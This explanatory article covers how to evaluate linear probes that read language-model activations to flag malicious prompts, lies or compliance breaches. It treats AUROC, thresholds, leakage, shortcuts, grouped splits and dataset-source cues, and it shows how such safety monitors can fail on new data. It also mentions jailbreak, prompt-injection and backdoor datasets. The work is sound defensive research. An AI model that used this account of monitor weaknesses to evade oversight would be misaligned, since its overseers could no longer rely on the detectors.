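# Leakage and shortcut checks for classifiers that read a model's internal activations

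## What a probe is and what its score measures

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, whose input is the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text. Only the classifier is trained, and the network's weights stay fixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to studies of linguistic structure, in which researchers tested whether a layer of a network carried information such as syntactic category or sentence length. Researchers now also train probes to monitor language models, for instance to flag malicious prompts or lies.

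One reason to use a probe is that it adds almost no computation, because the monitored model already computes the activations that the probe reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar performance. The other reason is that a model's activations may carry information that its output does not show, such as whether the model treats its own statement as true.

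Published probes often score near the maximum. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites detectors of malicious prompts that score above 0.99 out of 1. Many such high scores fall when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts.

### From text to score

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 numbers. To train a probe, an experimenter runs labelled texts through the model, stores one activation per text, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. For an activation x the probe computes

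s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, b is an offset, s is the score and p is the estimated probability of the positive class, say "malicious". The fitting procedure searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise. The boundary s = 0 is a flat surface that divides the space of activations in two. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w changes the score, so an activation can shift any distance at right angles to w without affecting it.

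The experimenter has to choose which layer and tokens the probe reads. Fomin takes the final layer at the last token of the user's message. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, rescales each coordinate to a common spread, and picks the layer by its performance on the training prompts alone. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of pooling over a whole conversation. A plain mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, while the last token alone did consistently badly. They suspect this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it.

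Some probes need no fitting procedure. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for breaches of written rules such as data-protection law. Its direction w is the average activation on texts that obey a rule minus the average on texts that break it, and ten labelled pairs are enough to compute it.

Some researchers replace the raw activation with the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that encodes each activation as a much longer vector of mostly zeros. Each entry is an SAE feature, which researchers hope will match one recognisable concept more closely than a single neuron does.

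One of the malicious prompts in Fomin's collection reads "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". Fomin's procedure wraps it in the model's chat format, runs Llama-3.1-8B on it, and keeps the 4,096 numbers at the final layer for the last token of the message. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. Suppose the result is 2.2 (the sums in this example are invented). Then p is 0.90, and with a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags the prompt. A benign prompt in the same collection asks about the difference between hardwood and softwood. If its sum is −1.4, p is 0.20 and the probe doesn't flag it. A coordinate gets a large weight because it helped separate the two labels in the training set, whether or not it has anything to do with firearms or the law.

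### AUROC

The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if three malicious prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine malicious-benign pairs. The malicious prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all three benign ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.4 outscores only the benign prompts at 0.3 and 0.2, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

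The name AUROC comes from a second way to compute the same number, as the area under a curve. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, the curve plots the share of malicious prompts scoring above it (the true positive rate) against the share of benign prompts scoring above it (the false positive rate). In the example, the curve has height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof that the two methods always agree. A tied pair counts as half. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes that a test set with only positives or only negatives has no AUROC, because it has no positive-negative pairs.

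Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 still shows that the activations hold information about the label. Without that information, the probe would order about half the pairs correctly, give or take chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 orders nine pairs in ten the wrong way round, so multiplying every score by −1 would raise its AUROC to 0.9.

An AUROC below 0.5 is usually caused by a cue that predicts one class in the training set and the other class in the test set. If malicious prompts were longer than benign ones in training but shorter in the test set, a probe that relies on length will rank the test set backwards. The cause can also be a mix-up over which class should score high. Sadhu and colleagues give high scores to texts that follow the rules, whereas other guardrails give them to violations, so they check their code against a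 reference implementation to avoid reversing the scores unnoticed. An experimenter who finds a low AUROC should not flip the sign and report the better figure, since the decision to flip came from the test labels. An AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that information is missing, because a cue that points the right way in half of a test set and the wrong way in the other half can produce the same value.

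### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm on each prompt, which AUROC does not supply. If all six scores in the example are halved, the malicious prompts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 and the benign ones 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 8/9, but no score reaches the 0.5 threshold. The probe therefore misses every malicious prompt, and its accuracy drops from 4/6 to 3/6.

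The same thing happens with real detectors on a larger scale. Sadhu and colleagues tested several guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text, on a benchmark of regulatory cases. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 score was only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Resetting the threshold on a ten-pair budget raised F1 to 0.804.

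For monitoring, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is more informative. The experimenter chooses a tolerable false positive rate, say 1%, sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of a sample of benign prompts exceed, and reports the share of malicious prompts that score above it. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, although their attention probe, one of the weighted averages, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a probe with these rates would raise about 23 false alarms for every case it caught.

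AUROC hides this because false positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. A probe could detect no positives in that region, detect all of them just beyond it, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

The false positive rate depends on the benign sample. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% rate on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users. For a linear probe on Llama-2, the rate rose to 19.8%. The share of attacks caught can change just as much. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test suite that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions. The same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, where toxic prompts receive lower scores. The ranking was also worse on OR-Bench,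 so the threshold accounts for only part of the loss.

### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage is one of two reasons a test score can be too high. It occurs when training or model selection uses information that would be unavailable for new data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe a classifier from histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, that was supposed to predict gene mutations in new patients. The training and test sets contained different observations of the same patients, so the classifier could do well by recognising the patient. A probe for malicious prompts would have the same problem if the training set contained a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) and the test set contained a light rewording of it.

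A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not the property the classifier should detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) made the term common. One of its examples is a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict the label because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

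The two problems need different remedies. In the histopathology case, the experimenter can keep the data and redo the split so that all observations of a patient fall on one side. A new random split would not have helped with the X-rays, because the token marks scans in both halves. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new images of the same kind well, but it did no better than chance on images where location no longer went with shape. Rules based on location, shape or the number of white pixels all fitted the original data equally well, and no test score can distinguish between them as long as training and test images come from the same distribution.

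Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly, as any spurious link between inputs and label that arises from data collection, sampling or processing. They include the pneumonia result as a case of sampling bias. Their definition suits a survey of scientific errors, but the narrower one is more useful for repairing a probe because it separates faults in the split from faults in the data.

### Four claims

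Researchers use a high score to support four claims: that the probe works on this data, that it works on new data, that the model represents the concept, and that the model uses that representation. They may cite a score of 0.99 for any of these claims, but each one needs different evidence.

The weakest claim one can make about a probe is that it works on the data at hand. Supporting that claim requires a test set free of leakage, a layer and settings chosen without the test labels, and enough examples to rule out luck. Ruling out luck is harder than it looks. Tsatsos reports error bars over eight rounds of training and testing but warns that they are too narrow, because any two rounds share six of their seven groups of training prompts.

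To show that a probe works on new data, experimenters have to test it on sources that weren't used in training. Tsatsos trained probes on four models with XSTest prompts. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of XSTest prompt absent from training, but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that merely sound harmful. The probes generalise, but far less well than their XSTest results alone would suggest. A claim about deployment also needs a threshold that holds on the new data.

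Claiming that a model represents a concept, such as harmfulness, requires more evidence than showing that a probe can predict it. Activations also encode the words, length and format of the text, and a probe can score well by using any of these that correlate with the label. The experimenter therefore has to show that a classifier with access only to the text does worse, and that the probe still works when the obvious cues no longer match the label. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. They call the difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity, and take high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. That seems too generous, because the control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not whether it relies on a shortcut. A shortcut predicts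 the real labels but not the random ones, so a probe that uses one will also have high selectivity. A low score does not prove that the information is absent either, since it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Whether the model uses the representation is a question about cause and effect, and no probe score can settle it. A network may carry information that its later layers ignore. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of intervention that bear on it. Amnesic probing removes from each activation its component along the probe's direction,

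x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

and the experimenter then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A clear change is evidence of use. No change is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, and the removal may itself be incomplete or damage other concepts. Activation patching works the other way round: the experimenter copies the component along w from a text that has the property into the model's processing of one that lacks it, and looks for a shift in the output towards the property.

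Not every application needs all four claims. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect, and cite probes that pick out triggered behaviour in deliberately backdoored models without explaining the mechanism. But they list evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of the method. For a filter, the claim about new data matters most, and the question of representation still bears on that claim. An operator can test a probe only on the sources available today, and if its score rests on a shortcut, a change in the wording or format of incoming prompts may be enough to make it fail.

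## How test data leaks into training

Leakage is usually accidental. For example, a dataset may contain two copies of the same prompt, or someone may plot accuracy by layer on the test set and report the peak.

### The taxonomy of Kapoor and Narayanan

Researchers in other sciences ran into these errors before probing researchers did. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from many fields and sorted the errors into eight types. The table lists their types, with a probing example added to each.

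| Type | What goes wrong | Example in probing |
|---|---|---|
| L1.1 No test set | The same data serve for training and testing | Reporting a probe's accuracy on its own training texts |
| L1.2 Pre-processing on training and test set | Steps such as filling in missing values or oversampling use the whole dataset | Scaling activations by statistics of all texts |
| L1.3 Feature selection on training and test set | The choice of inputs draws on test results | Picking SAE features or a layer by test score |
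| L1.4 Duplicates | The same item occurs in both sets | A jailbreak that the dataset lists twice |
| L2 Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome or would be missing in real use | Reading activations after the text has stated the verdict |
| L3.1 Temporal leakage | Test data predate training data, although the claim is about the future | Training on this year's jailbreaks and testing on last year's |
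| L3.2 Non-independence | Training and test samples come from the same people or units | Rewordings of one prompt on both sides |
| L3.3 Sampling bias | The test set does not represent the population in the claim | Testing only on blatant attacks |

In the 2022 preprint of the survey behind the taxonomy, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 329 papers. The 2023 article has 22 reviews, still from 17 fields, and 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their running online list had 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers, and none of the reviews was about probing.

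These counts are a lower bound on the number of flawed papers, because most of the reviews covered only the articles, not the code. They also don't give an error rate, since the list includes only reviews that found flawed papers. In those reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case study is civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperform logistic regression. One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and others reused a dataset with that flaw or included proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between methods as well as inflate scores, which matters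 for probes because researchers often compare them with simpler detectors.

### Exact and near duplicates

Suppose a probe classifies 70% of genuinely new prompts correctly. If half of the test items have near copies in the training set, and the probe always gets those right, its measured accuracy is

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85

If a share d of test items have copies in training and the probe's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is d + (1 − d)a. About 97% of test items would need a copy in training to raise a true accuracy of 0.70 to a measured 0.99, so duplicates are rarely the whole reason when a probe falls from 0.99 to 0.70 on new data.

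The probe does well on copies because similar activations get similar scores. The scores of a training activation x and its near copy x′ differ by w · (x′ − x), where w is the probe's weight vector. This difference is small when x and x′ are close. A probe with 4,096 inputs and fewer training texts than that can usually fit every training label, including arbitrary ones, unless the penalty on large weights is strong. The near copy then gets the label the probe memorised for the original.

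To remove exact copies, an experimenter can normalise spacing and capitals, compute a hash of each text (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts) and keep one text per hash. Finding near copies requires a similarity search. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) compared waveforms in one audio corpus and found 13 pairs of identical recordings with one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. Someone had exported the recordings twice, so the hashes differed and a check for identical files missed them. In another corpus, five pairs were overlapping slices of one long recording of laughter, shifted by a second or two. The audit removed 65 suspicious test clips from three corpora and recomputed the results.

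Probe experiments need the same check on the activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traces a leak to identical or nearly identical activation vectors, which can arise when an experimenter averages over the tokens of short or templated responses. The cross-validation routine balanced the labels in each fold but did not keep duplicates together, so a probe could score well by matching a test vector to its duplicate in the training data. The fix was to compare all vectors pairwise, give each cluster of duplicates an identifier, and assign whole clusters to folds.

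Keeping clusters together stops the leak, but deleting the extra copies is usually better because each item then counts only once in the test score. If a monitor's real traffic is repetitive, however, the repeated items belong in the test set.

### Variants of one template or problem

Researchers often build datasets by filling in a template or by rewriting a base problem several times. The variants share wording and subject, but deduplication may keep them all because they aren't duplicates. If they also share a label, a probe can learn to recognise the template and still do well on a random split.

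A grouped split remedies this leakage. The experimenter groups items by template, base problem or source document, then assigns whole groups rather than individual rows to folds, so all variants of an item end up on the same side of the train-test split.

A leaky split can also push the score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses NQ-Swap, a dataset with two versions of each question-answering example, one where the supplied context conflicts with the model's memory and one where it doesn't. When a random split separates the two versions, the test item has a near copy in training with the opposite label. A probe at layer 8 scored 0.244 on this split, well below chance, and 0.56 when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. The best layer reached about 0.88. Using the leaky split to choose a layer would have meant comparing layers partly by how strongly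 they encode the question's identity.

The effect of overlap between training and test data depends on whether recognising the group helps to predict the label. Recognising the group helps when all its variants have the same label and hurts when they come in pairs with opposite labels. If each group contains both labels and the probe has a strong signal to read, overlap may make little difference.

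Grouping prevents leakage only if the groups are chosen correctly. In the infant audio study, no group crossed the split in any corpus, but in one corpus each of the 207 clips was its own group, so the rule had no effect. The groups should match the claim, so an experimenter who claims that a classifier works on new people must hold out people, and likewise for new templates. Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies the same idea to whole datasets. Larger groups make the result less precise. With twelve templates and five folds, each fold tests on only two or three templates, so one odd template can noticeably change the result.

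### Several tokens from one prompt

Some probes read every token, or several points in a conversation, so one text supplies many training rows. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Its dataset has about 173,000 decision points from about 16,000 synthetic conversations, or roughly eleven per conversation.

Suppose an experimenter trained a probe on such data and put a random 80% of the rows in the training set. For a test row from a conversation with eleven rows, the chance that none of the other ten is in the training set is 0.2 to the power of ten, about one in ten million. Practically every test row would share a conversation with a training row. Their activations would be closely related, because the activation at a token depends on all the text before it and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of that text.

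The experimenter should therefore split by conversation. Each conversation in this dataset also has the ID of the scenario it was generated from, which allows a stricter split by scenario. To compute error bars, the experimenter should resample whole conversations with replacement, because resampling the 173,000 rows individually treats them as independent and makes the intervals too narrow.

### Scaling and feature selection on all the data

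Before fitting a probe, experimenters usually rescale each coordinate of the activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they compute these statistics on the whole dataset, the test texts influence the training inputs. This usually inflates the test score only slightly, because the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the labels and change little when a few hundred texts are added. Dimension reduction, which replaces the activation with a smaller number of combined coordinates, gives the test texts more influence because they affect which combinations are kept.

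Selecting coordinates by their relation to the label is far riskier. With 100 randomly labeled texts and activations of 4,096 independent noise values, the strongest correlation between any coordinate and the labels will be about 0.37 by chance. If the experimenter picks the few dozen most correlated coordinates using all 100 texts and only then starts cross-validation, the chance correlations also hold in the test folds, because those texts helped select the coordinates. The probe then scores well although there is nothing to learn. The same error can occur with SAE features, where a researcher may search tens of thousands of features for the handful that best separate two classes.

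All of these steps should use only the training folds. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes models for upcoming events in a story, computes the mean and standard deviation on the training stories and applies them unchanged to the validation and test stories. Oversampling the rarer class also has to happen after the split, since it creates copies that would otherwise end up in both the training and held-out data.

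Scaling can also leak information when the test data come from another source. Standardising the new dataset with its own mean removes any overall shift between the two sources. A monitor that scores one prompt at a time couldn't make this correction for a new source, because the mean of that source's data would not be available.

### Choosing the layer, token position, seed or threshold

The test set can influence each of the many choices in a probe experiment. For example, if an experimenter trains a probe at every layer and reports the best test score, that score will be too high on average, even when each layer's score is unbiased.

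The size of the bias is easy to work out when the activations contain no signal. With m positives and n negatives, the AUROC of a random scorer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation is √(101 / 30,000), or about 0.058. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 independent layers would average 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62. If the experimenter also tried ten token positions, the best of 320 independent combinations would average about 0.67. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.013 and the best of 32 layers would average 0.53.

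Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives from the one before. Neighbouring layers therefore hold much the same information, and classifiers trained on them tend to make the same errors. This makes the bias smaller than the calculation suggests. The bias also shrinks when the true score is close to 1, because the measured score has little room to rise above it.

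Measurements of the bias from picking the best layer vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on other folds, and finds average accuracy differences of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from. The resulting bias could be mistaken for an effect of model size, so the final version used twelve layers for every model.

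*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) finds a larger effect in networks that process recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 comparisons. In nine comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the network's output, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output. In one case, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. For researchers who want to know where in a network a concept is represented, these reversals matter more than the average drop in score.

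The same problem arises when the experimenter reports the best of several random seeds, or chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test set. With 50 positives, 50 negatives and no signal, a threshold chosen this way gives an accuracy of about 0.56 on average.

#### Selection on separate data

The simplest remedy is to set data aside for each choice. Sadhu and colleagues divide the labelled pairs of each domain into four parts: 40% to compute the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for a single final test. They group the texts so that none appears in two parts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation on the training data instead of a separate validation set, and keeps both members of a pair in the same fold. The study selects the layer with the highest AUROC out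 of 32, taking the earliest if several tie, and only then uses the evaluation sets.

When data are too scarce to set aside, nested cross-validation uses every item for both purposes at different times. With five outer folds, it works like this:

1. Put one outer fold aside.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the other four folds, for every candidate layer, token position and penalty strength.
3. Take the best combination and refit the probe on all four folds.
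4. Score the fold from step 1 once, then repeat the procedure for each of the other outer folds.

Scaling and feature selection go inside the loops, and both loops need grouped splits. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, so the score describes the whole procedure rather than one particular probe. The computation is modest for linear probes. With 32 layers, five penalty strengths and five folds in each loop, the procedure needs about 4,000 fits, but the language model only has to process each text once.

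*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows why it matters to keep tuning and testing separate when a dataset is small. Its probe has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it will fit the training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. The study chooses the penalty in an inner loop and measures accuracy in an outer one. It then shuffles the labels 200 times at each layer and reruns the whole procedure each time to measure the probe's accuracy when the labels are meaningless. To support a claim about the best layer, a researcher should also repeat the search over layers within every shuffle. Otherwise, the highest real score across all layers is compared with shuffled scores from single layers.

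Separate validation data don't help much if they contain too few cases. *PRISM* (2026), a study of unsafe actions by models that call tools, uses validation responses to select a layer for each model. For Qwen, those responses include only two unsafe actions, both from the same family of scenarios. The share of unsafe actions caught can then only be 0, one half or 1, which is a poor basis for ranking layers. *PRISM* warns against treating the best layer's score as independent confirmation of the choice.

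A probe on a layer chosen by validation can still do poorly in the final evaluation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and both probes were weak or near chance in most evaluations. The study's main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which were selected with role-play data.

#### The baseline after a search

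Sadhu and colleagues raise a different problem with layer selection. They ran random directions through their own pipeline, choosing the best of 17 layers on the validation set and scoring on the test set. The random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.71. The test data played no part in choosing the layer, so this score can't have been inflated by picking the highest of 17 test scores.

The proposed explanation is that a random direction overlaps slightly with the true one, positively in some layers and negatively in others, and the search picks a layer where the overlap helps. Unlike sampling noise, the effect does not fade with more data. On a sentiment dataset, the random directions still reached 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. On other sentiment datasets and datasets of true and false statements, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 with layer selection and between 0.49 and 0.51 without it.

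Sadhu and colleagues conclude that absolute probe scores are inflated and that readers should compare their probe's 0.952 with 0.714 instead of 0.5. The comparison is right, but "inflated" is confusing because the test score is still a fair estimate of the probe's performance on similar new cases. The score is weaker evidence for the fitted direction than a comparison with 0.5 suggests, since any direction put through the same search could have achieved part of it.

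### Audits of published probes

To audit for leakage, researchers repeat an evaluation with a stricter split and compare the scores. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors of wrong answers on ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. One detector is a small neural network that reads the activation at the last token of the model's answer. On Llama, its AUROC fell from 0.904 with a random split of the questions to 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. (The 0.765 is from the paper's table; the running text gives 0.730.) The AUROC of their own detector, which removes an influential keyword from the question and measures how the model's preference changes, fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

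The two evaluations also average over splits differently, so having the same people in the training and test data may not explain the whole gap. It probably explains most of it, because the keyword detector's score barely fell under a similar change of protocol. Plausibly, the model makes more mistakes about some people than about others, so recognising the person helps a detector predict mistakes. When Tong and colleagues trained the activation detector on ScientistQA and applied it to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, it scored 0.677. The grouped score predicted this result better, although the change of subject may also have affected it.

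Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used probes to detect whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contains a wrong value. Their dataset has 500 base problems, each in a clean version and one or more corrupted ones. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 across five model configurations, and in most of them the score was slightly higher with this grouping. This is unsurprising because every problem occurs with both labels, so recognising the problem does not reveal the label.

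All 500 of Goel and colleagues' problems come from twelve template functions, so folds that hold out problems still share templates, although they write that no template appears in both training and test folds. In a more informative test, they trained the probe on four kinds of arithmetic error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and error type. This rules out a probe that merely memorises the signature of each error type, but it does not show whether the probe works on a new kind of problem.

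In Sadhu and colleagues' compliance benchmark, 68% of test cases share a source rule with a training case. They rescored the probe on the remaining cases without retraining it, and its mean AUROC over 19 domains was 0.962, compared with 0.956 on the full test sets. The probe computes a difference between two averages, which leaves it little capacity to memorise individual rules.

The AUROC for one domain, fundamental rights, fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 of its 200 cases were left (18 violations and 13 compliant cases), and an AUROC from so few cases has a standard error of about 0.09. The drop may be noise, and Sadhu and colleagues attribute it to the small sample and a weak signal in that domain. The good results need the same caution, because eight other domains had 30 or fewer cases left and all scored exactly 1.0, which raises the reassuring average. Rescoring a subset takes little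 work, but the subset may be easier or harder than the rest, and it is smallest where the overlap is greatest. Retraining on grouped folds takes more work but keeps all the test cases.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also compares familiar and unseen attack templates, but this comparison is no longer usable. In November 2026, Mitra added a note stating that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

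Even a clean split does not rule out shortcuts, because a cue that correlates with the label in every group will still be there however the groups are divided. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their clean and corrupted contexts differ in the inserted value itself, so its digits, units, size and length partly reveal the label in every fold. On the benchmark of Sadhu and colleagues, a classifier given only word counts, without the rule, has an AUROC of 0.896, not far below the probe's 0.952. Moving cases between training and test sets can't show whether the probe relies on the same words.

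## When the dataset gives away the label

Some cues remain after any random or grouped split because of how researchers assemble benchmarks. To get enough examples of both classes, they pool public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only ordinary requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14 sources. In a pool like this, a prompt's source can predict its label. A probe may then score well by recognising the layout of an email corpus or the stock phrases of a jailbreak collection, even if it detects nothing malicious in the prompt.

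### What the source alone is worth

Suppose a benchmark has four datasets of equal size. Dataset A contains only malicious prompts, B contains only benign ones, and C and D are each half malicious and half benign. A classifier that uses only the source dataset scores each prompt by the fraction of prompts in that dataset that are malicious, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C and D.

Half of the malicious prompts come from A, and they outscore every benign prompt. The other half come from C and D. They outscore the benign prompts from B, which make up half of all benign prompts, and tie with the rest. Since a tie counts as half, their share of correctly ordered pairs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The AUROC is therefore

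0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875

If every dataset had only one class, there would be no ties and the AUROC would be 1.0, but the classifier still could not tell a malicious prompt from a benign one in the same dataset.

The main study of this problem in probes is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie*. Its benchmark pools 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, code or tool outputs that an AI agent will read. For most of the analysis, Fomin merges two datasets that share a system prompt, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both, although two of those last six are more than 90% malicious.

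The listed dataset sizes and malicious shares imply that a classifier using only each prompt's source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97 on this benchmark. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 under cross-validation, so it must also separate some malicious and benign prompts within the mixed datasets, but recognising the source could account for most of its score.

### How well activations identify the source

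To check whether the probe could tell which dataset a prompt came from, Fomin trained a logistic regression to predict the dataset. Its predictions were correct for 96.6% of prompts with SAE features from layer 27, and for 89.1% with raw activations from layer 31. Always guessing the largest dataset would be correct about 14% of the time.

The datasets in this benchmark differ in obvious ways. Every prompt in Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attacks, comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a particular password. Prompts in LLMail, a set of injection attacks, have a subject line and an email body. InjecAgent, another injection dataset, includes definitions of the tools an agent can call.

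A classifier can still tell the sources apart after such markers are deleted. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, adapted Torralba and Efros's 2011 experiment on image collections to seven datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. They removed duplicates and dataset-specific markers, hid the chatbot's replies, and trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations to identify the source dataset. The probe was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

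Length doesn't explain why the probe can tell the datasets apart. In a test with three of the datasets, the probe reached 72.5% accuracy and a classifier given only the number of turns and words reached 38.8%, with chance at 33.3%. Suh and Chang also matched pairs of datasets by topic, purpose, type of follow-up, number of turns and message length. The probe's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed between 75% and 83%, with chance at 50%. Experimenters should therefore expect a probe to recognise the sources even in a benchmark balanced by topic and length.

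A cue from the source may be unrelated to the content. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a brain-scan benchmark whose tumour-free images come from a different source than those with tumours. A classifier that used only the file headers separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.959. On a chest X-ray benchmark, the same kind of classifier reached 0.992 under cross-validation within the training pool but 0.496, or chance level, on the official test split.

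A source classifier can show that a shortcut is available, but not that the probe for malicious prompts uses it. To find out how much the probe depends on the sources it was trained on, the experimenter has to test it on a source that was not in its training data.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the experimenter trains a new probe for every dataset in the benchmark, each time leaving that dataset out of training and using it as the test set. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

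LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a metric such as accuracy. The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how classifiers cope with new kinds of data. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which applies it to facial expressions, adds the rule that nothing from the held-out dataset may influence training or the choice of settings.

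Holding out a dataset is a meaningful test only if the datasets are distinct. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, therefore audits 14 candidate sources before holding any out. For each source, it computes the fraction of prompts that share a run of 13 words with another source of the same class. It also measures how similar each prompt is to its nearest neighbour in those other sources.

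Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. LODO does not fully eliminate this leakage, although the paper says it does, because when the experimenter holds out one dataset, copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in the training set. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, lower the LODO scores relative to cross-validation.

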